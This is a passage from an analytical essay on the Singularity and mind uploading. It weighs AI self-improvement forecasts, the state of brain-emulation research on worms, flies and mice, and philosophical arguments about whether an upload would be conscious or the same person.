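which is Moravec's equation again. If r stays above 1, the equation reaches infinity. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it is slower. For AI software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of AI's power takes about 89 per cent as long as the one before. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the one before. The estimate favours acceleration slightly, but the range includes a runaway and a rapid fizzle. And r could fall as the easy improvements run out, as Thorstad would expect.

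A second problem is that one slow step can hold up everything else. If machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly, the remaining tenth still limits the speed-up to tenfold. Experiments are an obvious example. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Hendrik Luuk, 2026) describes a simulation in which intelligence helped researchers choose what to test but did not shorten the tests. Even a researcher that always chose the best available test took about 9 units of time when tests were quick, and about 900 when each test took a hundred times as long.

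Bottlenecks of this kind would stop growth in Yudkowsky's series from reaching infinity in a finite time. If every doubling also needed three months in a factory, however fast the designers thought, the doublings would take 2¼ + 1¼ + ¾ + ½ + ... years, a sum that grows without limit. Growth would still approach one doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year, so there could be an upheaval without a singularity. Bottlenecks hold back AI research less than brain research, because many AI experiments run on computers, while brain research mostly needs living or preserved tissue. Software could therefore improve explosively while laboratory work still delayed uploading.

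Thorstad's next objection is that huge increases in computing bring modest increases in performance. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, makes the same point with chess, where computer ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while the computing behind them grew exponentially. In his 2005 talk, Vinge similarly suggested that the Singularity might not happen if the best possible software improved only with the logarithm of the hardware's power.

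The chess result is weaker than it looks because a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so nobody can settle whether ability itself is growing exponentially. This is also a problem for believers in the Singularity. It is safer to ask what machines can do and how fast they do it.

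Physical limits rule out truly infinite growth. Transistors are already only about ten atoms across, according to Thorstad, and energy and money for new factories are finite. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think human brains are near them, and growth that stopped far above human intelligence would still count as an intelligence explosion.

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. In his model, growth depends mainly on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as human labour. If they replace them easily enough, cheap computing takes over more and more of the economy and growth speeds up. Otherwise, the economy has plenty of computing but is short of everything else. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, reports that four of the model's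 six predictions had the wrong sign. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing when the model predicted it would speed up. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an effective altruism forum, reports that he concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

These tests are good evidence that the economy was not accelerating in the years Nordhaus studied, but weaker evidence about 2100. A feedback loop could start inside a few AI companies and hardly affect national productivity until those companies' products had spread. His data also predate modern language models.

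### AI research that speeds itself up

The newest evidence comes from testing AI models on the kind of work AI companies do themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

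In a November 2026 report on how well AI can do AI research, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The shorter doubling time is real acceleration, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time. But one shortening does not show that growth is hyperbolic, which would require every doubling to take less time than the last. During this period, developers also began training models to reason at length and spent far more on computing. Either change could have moved progress from one exponential to a steeper one.

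A model that could complete at least half of all tasks, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. The time-horizon curve could therefore reach infinity on a definite date even if the model's intelligence were finite.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down a great deal. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already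 speeding up research at one company.

If that estimate is right, the feedback loop has started. But a speed-up can be large without growing. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast and stay there. Davidson and colleagues therefore separate the jump in speed when AI takes over the work from what happens afterwards, when progress might either keep accelerating or slow down again. They describe three loops:

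| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Software and chip design | Many months to make enough new chips | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold, and more with solar power from space |

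These probabilities are judgments, and they assume that AI has fully automated the work and that no regulation or conflict gets in the way. The last probability is highest because robots that can build everything needed to make more robots would grow in number exponentially even without better designs, and any improvement would accelerate that growth. The room for growth is measured in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. Davidson and colleagues equate the ten-trillion-fold gain from software with about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would be a large but finite amount of progress.

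In 2026, AI does some of the work of improving AI software, while people still build the chip factories. Rising budgets make it hard to tell how strong the software feedback loop is, because more money would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. The clearest sign of runaway growth would be research that kept getting faster after AI had taken over the work and spending on computers had stopped rising.

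## Copying a brain into a computer

Even if computers become as powerful as Kurzweil expects, uploading a person would still require scanning that person's brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a program and running it. Faster computers mainly help with the last step. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) treat these steps as separate problems in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford.

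The two call the result an emulation, a model that behaves as the brain does because the same processes go on inside it. A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues explain the difference with a diary in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). A language model trained on someone's diary could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that there was none.

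### Getting the information out of the head

Moravec described the most vivid procedure in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and again in *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from it. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who stays awake throughout:

1. The surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain.
2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing between the neurons.
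3. The surgeon writes a program that models the top layer of tissue, and adjusts it until its signals match the real ones almost perfectly.
4. The patient holds down a button that makes the program's output override the tissue's, and checks that nothing feels different.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of cells and starts on the next one.

At the end, the skull is empty and the program is running the patient's mind. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the computer is connected to a new body. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec lets readers treat the procedure as a thought experiment, but says he considers it a real and highly desirable possibility for the foreseeable future.

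The story takes the hardest parts for granted. It assumes that the surgeon already comprehensively understands how human brains are built, and that the hand can read and override the signals of individual neurons through living tissue. The button is also a weaker test than it looks, because a few seconds could show that the program passes on the right signals, but not that it will still form lasting memories next week.

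Kurzweil thought slicing a dead brain would be the quickest method to develop. In his 2001 essay, he proposes freezing a brain, preferably just before its owner would have died anyway, and examining it one very thin layer at a time. He mentions a plan to scan a mouse at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and says this is very close to the resolution needed. Participants in the Oxford workshop wanted to record blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, 6,400 of which would fit in a cube 200 nanometres wide, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less.

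Laboratories now use a version of this method. They preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The pictures show the shapes of cells and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires.

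The images also require enormous storage. Kurzweil estimated that a finished description of one brain would need thousands of trillions of bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw images of a human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is hundreds of thousands of times more. Good compression could reduce that by a factor of about 100, and researchers wouldn't have to keep the images forever, but they would still have to process them before deleting them.

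Kurzweil's preferred way to scan a living person's brain was with nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the nearby neurons and synapses, and send out the results by radio. He argued that scanners already produce very detailed pictures when they are close enough to the tissue, so the main remaining obstacles were size and cost. But most synapses do not touch a capillary, so the robots would have to image individual synapses through the tissue in between. He does not explain what instrument of that size could do this.

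### How much computing a brain needs

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity is a simple multiplication:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He counts connections because he thinks most of the brain's computing happens there, and he allows one calculation each time a connection is used. His estimate would be ten times higher if neurons had 10,000 connections each, and another twenty times higher if each use of a connection took twenty calculations to simulate.

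Moravec started from the retina instead, because computer vision programs can do a similar job. About a million fibres carry the retina's results to the brain, each delivering around ten results a second. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions per result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10¹³ instructions per second, which is 2,000 times less than Kurzweil's figure.

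In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec concedes that an estimate of this kind assumes a coarse model, in which one efficient program does the job of a few hundred neurons. Modelling each neuron separately would take more computing power, "maybe a lot". The coarse figure may be reasonable for building a machine that sees as well as a person, but it is less useful for uploading, because a copy of you has to preserve whatever your neurons do differently from everyone else's.

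Sandberg and Bostrom therefore give a separate estimate for each level of detail. The last column below shows how much longer a buyer with a fixed budget would wait under each estimate than under Kurzweil's, if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 7 years less |
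| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 10 years |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 32 years |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 49 years |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 60 years |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 150 years |

(The factors they list for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, a small slip at this scale.)

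In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Kurzweil wrote that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. That is fair if growth keeps speeding up as he predicted, but at the recent pace, getting from the computing power needed for level 4 to that needed for level 6 would take about 40 years. A rich project could avoid much of the wait, since a billion dollars buys a million times as much computing as $1,000, a gain equal to about 34 years of progress. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computers would be able to run a level 5 emulation of a human brain before the middle of the century.

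Brain emulation assumes that below some level, the details stop mattering. A program that imitates an old computer can ignore the exact currents in the computer's circuits, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, and small disturbances grow until they change the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains behaved the same way. Brains cope with a lot of internal noise, which suggests that many small details don't matter much. But nobody knows which ones can be left out, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question.

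### Why nobody has uploaded a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and is usually said to have 302 neurons, though Zanichelli and colleagues count 300. In 1986, after about fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system. They used coloured pens to trace neurons through printed electron-microscope pictures. The diagram contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

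An ordinary home computer can run a model with 302 neurons, so computing power is not the main obstacle to emulating the worm. Forty years after the diagram appeared, no model reproduces everything the animal does, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

One reason is that a wiring diagram shows which cells touch but not what happens when a signal arrives. Researchers need electrical measurements from individual cells to work that out, but they have them for only a small part of the worm's nervous system. Most of its neurons also seem to change their voltage gradually instead of firing pulses, so models built around pulses don't fit them.

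Another reason is that much of the worm's signalling bypasses the connections between its neurons. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between cells not joined by a synapse. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers switched on single neurons with light and watched how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes the wiring diagram did not predict. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

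The 1986 diagram also combined pieces of several worms. Later maps suggest that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. This variation matters a great deal for copying one particular worm, though it may not matter for modelling worms in general.

Modellers have made progress anyway. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced basic crawling, but its simulated neurons controlled the body without receiving feedback from it. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, along with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does. Its makers could check only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. They estimated the properties of the rest from cells with similar functions, and chose synaptic strengths that gave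 realistic overall activity.

Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. The group's results suggest that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Virtual flies

The fruit fly provides better evidence for the optimists. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's mistakes took about 33 person-years of work.

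Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that turned this diagram into a working model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A neuron's predicted chemical transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others, and the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. The team had only one number left to adjust, the effect of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

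The team then tested 164 predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were right. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone can explain much of what some circuits do. But flies share the circuits for feeding and grooming, and the tests did not cover the lasting habits that differ even between genetically identical flies, such as a tendency to turn left. The model's neurons also stay silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out gap junctions and most effects of the chemicals that change a brain's overall state.

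In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a model of the same 139,255 neurons controlling a virtual body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the model with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". That figure probably comes from Shiu's test, which measured predictions about circuits, not how well a virtual body moves. The virtual fly can't form memories, because its connections never change.

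A larger map, of a male fly, followed in September. It has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain. Within weeks programmers had used it to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code for these demonstrations and found that most did not simulate the whole path from sensation to movement. One programmer, whose fly seemed to play a game of hitting blocks in time to music, admitted that it had been overtrained on a single track and failed on others. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

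A virtual animal can mislead people by moving realistically even when it has the wrong brain. In *The digital sphinx*, published in August 2026, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's virtual body. A worm has no legs, so the team trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual animal walked very much like a real fly, but the team calls it "biologically meaningless". The trained network could make up for the wrong brain, so realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated accurately, at least when a trained network connects the brain to the body.

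Comparing neural activity in the model with that in the animal gives better evidence. Xu Yue (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports on a virtual fly that researchers from the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented at a neuroscience meeting in November. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that of living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn. The result is a success, but it covers only steering and not a fly's whole mind.

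### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest detailed map from a mammal covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. The MICrONS consortium, which published the full results in 2025, first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living animal over six days. It then sliced and photographed the same tissue, and software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is rare to have both activity and wiring from one animal, and the combination lets researchers study how one depends on the other. But by January 2025, people had checked the long output fibres of only about 1,700 of these neurons.

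Models of rodent cortex have so far mostly relied on estimated wiring. A 2020 model from the Allen Institute has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The researchers connected them using statistics from many experiments, adjusted the connections until firing rates looked right, and compared the model's responses to moving stripes with recordings from mice. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex with 14.2 billion synapses, and joined cells where their branches came close enough to touch. The model's activity resembled that of living tissue in several tests. However, different combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths can produce almost the same activity, so matching the activity of real tissue does not prove that a model has the right combination.

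The largest human map at this level of detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that map. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that complete maps of the relevant features of a human brain would be possible by the third decade of this century, which has four years left.

Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500, adjusted for inflation, in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that imaging one mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take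 more than 100,000 microscopes.

### What faster computers do not supply

Faster computers would not by themselves make uploaded minds possible. A single graphics chip can already simulate a network the size of an insect's brain, and large clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human one. But the human-scale simulations use simplified neurons, and their connections are guesses because nobody has measured the right ones. More computing speed would not supply those measurements.

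More computing power helps software trace neurons and lets modellers try many more settings. Simulating a whole mammal's brain would also require far more memory and faster links between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues now consider a bigger problem than raw speed. But the main shortage is of biological data.

Recording the brain's activity is especially difficult. The usual method makes neurons glow when they are active, but the glow changes too slowly to show every pulse. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The record for a mouse was about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of its brain. Light scatters in tissue, and instruments take up space and produce heat, so recording every neuron in a living human brain may never be practical.

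Mapping a dead brain is easier in this respect because the tissue doesn't move and researchers can take their time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning the rules that connect structure to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using those rules to fill in the missing activity of larger brains. A young zebrafish is a promising candidate, since researchers have recorded about 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours and in 2025 expected a wiring map of the same fish within about a year. If the rules carry over to mammals, researchers would not have to record a whole human brain. Otherwise, even with a perfect wiring map of a person, modellers would face the same problem as the worm researchers of 1986, but with several hundred million times as many neurons.

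### The optimists' reply

Optimists can point out that the field has moved quickly with very few people in it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Recordings of neural activity now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008. Tracing a fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work in 2018 and 19 minutes a few years later, largely because the software improved. Such fast progress by so few people is a good reason to expect more if governments or companies start spending heavily.

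They also argue that copying a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom think it may be enough to know the parts, how they are connected and how each part affects its neighbours. The fly model, for example, predicted how circuits behave without any theory of feeding. Kurzweil cites an experiment in San Diego in which artificial neurons joined a network of living neurons from a spiny lobster, and the mixed network behaved like a natural one. Those researchers could compare their network with the natural one, but nearly all the cells in a human brain have never been recorded in a way that would allow this.

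The boldest reply is that superhuman AI will solve the remaining problems. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year of their work would be like a millennium of ours. On this view, the number of remaining problems hardly matters, because such minds will solve even the one that looks hardest today in a few months.

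This argument assumes that thinking is the main thing slowing the work. Xinzhiyuan's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) reports that the map of the male fly took ten years and 44 person-years of human correction. Two days after the map was published, a graduate student in Georgia, helped only by an AI model, had it steering a fly around the game *Minecraft*. The AI made the programming very fast, but the student needed the map, which existed only because other people had already prepared, sliced and photographed the fly. Even superhuman researchers would have to wait for animals to grow, learn and age.

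The argument also assumes that the measurements contain enough information to identify the right model. If two models fit every recording equally well, a more intelligent researcher still can't tell which one matches the brain. Researchers would need another experiment, such as silencing a neuron and seeing what changes. They can run it on another worm or fly. But once they have sliced a particular person's brain, they can no longer stimulate it, so everything that made that person different has to be recoverable from the preserved tissue.

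Some people hope to have their brains preserved until the technology is ready. If the preserved brain keeps the details needed to copy it, it would make little difference to them whether the research took twenty years or two hundred. But the people preserving brains today have to choose a method before anyone knows which details those are.

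## Whether the copy would be the same person

Suppose a program copied from a preserved brain is perfect, and it recalls the person's childhood and asks after the family. Even with better scanners, the family could not find out whether the program feels anything, or whether it is the person who died. These are separate problems, because a copy could be conscious and still be somebody else. Chalmers gives the example of a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would be as conscious as he is, but Chalmers would not survive being killed just because the twin was spared.

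### Whether an upload would feel anything

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Other philosophers think only living things can be conscious. If they are right, an upload might talk and act like the person but would experience none of the extra centuries of life.

Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment known as the "fading qualia" argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Surgeons replace a patient's neurons with chips, one at a time:

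1. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron would have done.
2. The patient therefore behaves just as she would have without the surgery, and still says she is conscious.
3. When no neurons remain, her consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
4. If it vanished suddenly, one chip made the difference. The surgeons could split that step into smaller ones, until swapping some tiny part of a neuron switched off a whole mind. This is very hard to believe.
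5. If it faded, there was a time when she saw only in black and white, say, but insisted that colours looked as bright as ever. She would be completely wrong about her own experience without showing any sign of it.
6. So her consciousness probably stayed, and a full upload would be conscious too.

The fading step is the easiest to doubt, because people can be badly wrong about what they see. Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* describes epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If the word "hat" flashed on the left, a patient could pick out a hat with his left hand while insisting that he had seen nothing. He made this mistake because the half of his brain that controls speech never received the word. In Chalmers's case, however, every signal still arrives, so nothing in the brain's workings would explain the mistake.

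A defender of the biological view can also say that the patient's reports prove nothing, because the chips guarantee that she will say the same things whether or not she feels anything. This seems right, and it means that nobody could check whether an upload is conscious by asking it. Kurzweil concedes in his essay "Who am I — What am I" that any consciousness detector would have philosophical assumptions built into it. The essay is reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once they show all the right cues, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction.

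Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend the biological view in *Position*. They imagine a single power socket and two systems that need it: an AI that begs for its life, and the incubator of a premature baby who cannot beg. They argue that it is permissible to unplug the AI but not the incubator. On their view, experience is a basic feature of reality, and a separate conscious subject always appears physically as a living body that maintains itself against decay. They think feeling depends on what a living being undergoes, but is distinct from it. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic feels nothing, but still undergoes the loss and wakes up with nine toes. They regard a program as a mimic, however well it talks, because it has no life to maintain. They are writing about AI, but the same argument would apply to an uploaded brain, since it would also be a program.

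They are right that nobody has shown minds to be independent of their material. But they define consciousness as experience that is undergone, so machines lack it by definition. If a machine had feelings without being alive, they say, those feelings would need a different word. That will not satisfy someone deciding whether to upload, who wants to know whether the upload would feel joy and pain, whatever those feelings are called.

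Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but nobody knows how neurons could be either, and he sees no difference in principle between them. A biological theorist would answer that neurons are alive. The functionalist can ask what being alive contributes. If it changes how the brain works, a good enough emulation would include the change. If it changes nothing the brain does, it has no effect on what people say about their own consciousness, and it would be odd if what they say were right. I find that a difficult question for the biological view, but observation cannot settle the dispute, because every creature people agree is conscious is alive and has a brain.

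People at AI companies also disagree about machine consciousness. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, the in-house philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects many researchers to treat AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness fairly soon. It also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who says that AIs feel nothing and must stay that way. An upload would have a stronger claim to consciousness than a chatbot, because it would reproduce the workings of a brain that was conscious.

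### The pattern and the jelly

Even if the upload is conscious, it might not be you. Most hopes of uploading rely on a view Moravec called "pattern identity", which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He contrasted this with "body identity", the view that a person lasts only as long as the body's material does.

Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern, because the body's matter is constantly replaced. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes all the time, but the pattern can last for years. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* adds that when a deaf person's brain works with a cochlear implant, a small part of that person already operates as a technological pattern.

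Kurzweil exaggerates when he says all the particles change within weeks. Most neurons in the cerebral cortex live as long as the person, and much of the DNA inside them is not replaced. Still, hardly anyone thinks survival depends on keeping those particular atoms.

The bigger problem is that the argument shows only that you can survive without the same atoms, not that the same pattern is enough. A brain remains a single working organ while it replaces its molecules, so someone who thinks she is her brain can accept everything Kurzweil says about atoms. His comparison to a stream even supports her view, since an identical ripple in another stream would be a second ripple.

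Moravec argues that a person is like a message. He prints the sentence "I am not jelly" and points out that thousands of copies of his book still contain only one message, which survives until the last copy and the last memory of it are gone. But a person, unlike a message, can feel pain. If two copies of a person are awake and only one has a headache, it is hard to see how they could be one person.

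### Two claimants

Parfit imagines a man who often travels to Mars by Teletransporter. The machine records the state of all his cells, destroys his body and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. One day a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He talks to his replica over a video link, and the replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. If the man pinches himself, his replica feels nothing.

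The two men are exactly similar, as two white billiard balls can be, but they are still two. If both were the original traveller, they would also have to be each other. Chalmers turns a case like this into an argument against uploading:

1. If the original person survives the scan, the upload is someone else.
2. If the upload is someone else in that case, it is also someone else when the scan destroys the original.
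3. So a person does not survive a scan that destroys the brain.

Some philosophers reject the second premise. They think you continue as whatever later being is most closely related to you, which would be the upload only if your brain no longer existed. But then whether the upload is you could depend on whether a technician in another room has destroyed your brain.

Moravec rejects the first premise instead. At the moment of copying, he says, both copies are you, and destroying either one immediately would kill nobody. If they lived apart for a year, destroying one would be murder, because they would have become different people. He dismisses as an "evolutionary hangover" the fear of dying when a recent backup exists. But if a year of new experiences turns a copy into a different person, it ought to do the same to somebody who never uploads. Moravec comes close to accepting this when he says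 that all development can be interpreted as "incremental death and new birth". In that case, pattern identity offers much less than people usually mean by survival.

Kurzweil is less confident. In his essay he imagines somebody telling him one morning that they have recreated him in a more durable form and no longer need his old body. "I may beg to differ," he writes. He reasons that the copy would share his pattern but would not be him, since he might not know it existed, so destroying the original would be the end of him. He concludes that gradual replacement would be the end of him too, because it also leaves a new Kurzweil and no old one. Yet his body is already replacing its particles. He wonders whether someone else who merely seems like him is constantly taking his place, and he leaves the question open.

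If the copy has his pattern but is not him, then having the same pattern cannot be enough to make someone the same person. This is a problem for him because he calls himself a patternist. He might resolve it by questioning his claim that sudden and gradual replacement are equivalent. Both end with the same result, but how the new brain came about might matter.

Parfit replies that identity is not what matters. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines operations that replace anywhere from none to all of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If replacing none leaves you alive and replacing all of them leaves only a replica, there should be a boundary between the two. But it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could make the difference, and nobody could ever find the boundary, because the person who woke up would always think he was you. An indivisible soul would guarantee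 an answer, but Parfit sees no good evidence for souls. Without one, he thinks, you could know everything that happened in the operation and still have to choose how to describe it, just as you could know about every tree on a hill and still wonder whether to call them a copse.

Parfit concludes that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival", because the memories, intentions and character continue. Parfit (1987) notes that this view is close to a Buddhist one. Parfit's view is the best philosophical support for uploading, but it does not offer quite what Kurzweil's readers want. He makes replication look better partly by arguing that ordinary survival amounts to less than people thought. The dying man on Earth would have to believe that he was losing very little, and Parfit admits that such claims are hard to believe about oneself.

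### One per cent a month

Chalmers thinks gradual replacement offers the best chance of survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Call the result after n months Dave(n):

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's: Dave(n+1) = Dave(n).
2. If a = b and b = c, then a = c, so Dave(100) is the original Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first step can be asked about smaller replacements, down to a single neuron. To keep rejecting it, they would have to say that replacing one neuron could kill a person. Chalmers then speeds the process up from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at all of these speeds, he would seem to survive an instant replacement too.

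Arguing from small steps can lead to false conclusions, though. Parfit describes another range of operations, in which the new cells are less and less like the old ones, until the result is a replica of the film star Greta Garbo. Each step is tiny, but the replica is clearly not Parfit. Chalmers's case is stronger because Dave's memories and character stay the same throughout. But his argument then depends mostly on the continuity of Dave's mind, and those who think a person is a living organism will not accept that this is enough.

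Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that you might survive slow replacement but not scanning and copying. A tree survives if its cells change gradually, but swapping them all at once would produce a new tree. On his account, a lasting object causes its own later states, and a new part needs time to become established in the object. In his model of an object with 100 parts, each new part takes three units of time to become established. At one replacement per unit of time, established parts make 97 per cent of the causal contribution to the next state. They make 70 per cent at ten replacements per unit, and none if all the parts change at once.

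This gives Kurzweil a reason to treat sudden and gradual replacement differently. But the percentage falls smoothly as replacement speeds up, with no cutoff at which replacement becomes too fast. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival. Parfit could also ask why anyone should care which parts caused the resulting mind if that mind is the same either way.

Few believers want to spend eternity with exactly the mind they have now. Fortune quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that even if chips can preserve consciousness, after too many enhancements "the person who remains may not even be you". People might end their own lives this way without realising it. In the same article, Kurzweil says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". That may show that enhanced people would still be human, but Schneider is asking whether they would be the same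 individuals. If the artificial part of a mind started with the same power as the biological part and doubled every year, the biological part would supply only about a thousandth of the total after ten years.

Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. The Garbo case makes this doubtful, because a series of small changes could turn a person into Greta Garbo or anyone else.

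### A mind that lives for thousands of years

Even if uploading worked perfectly, Vinge's worry about endless life would remain. He feared that a mind that lived forever would have to either repeat itself like a tape loop or outgrow the person it started as.

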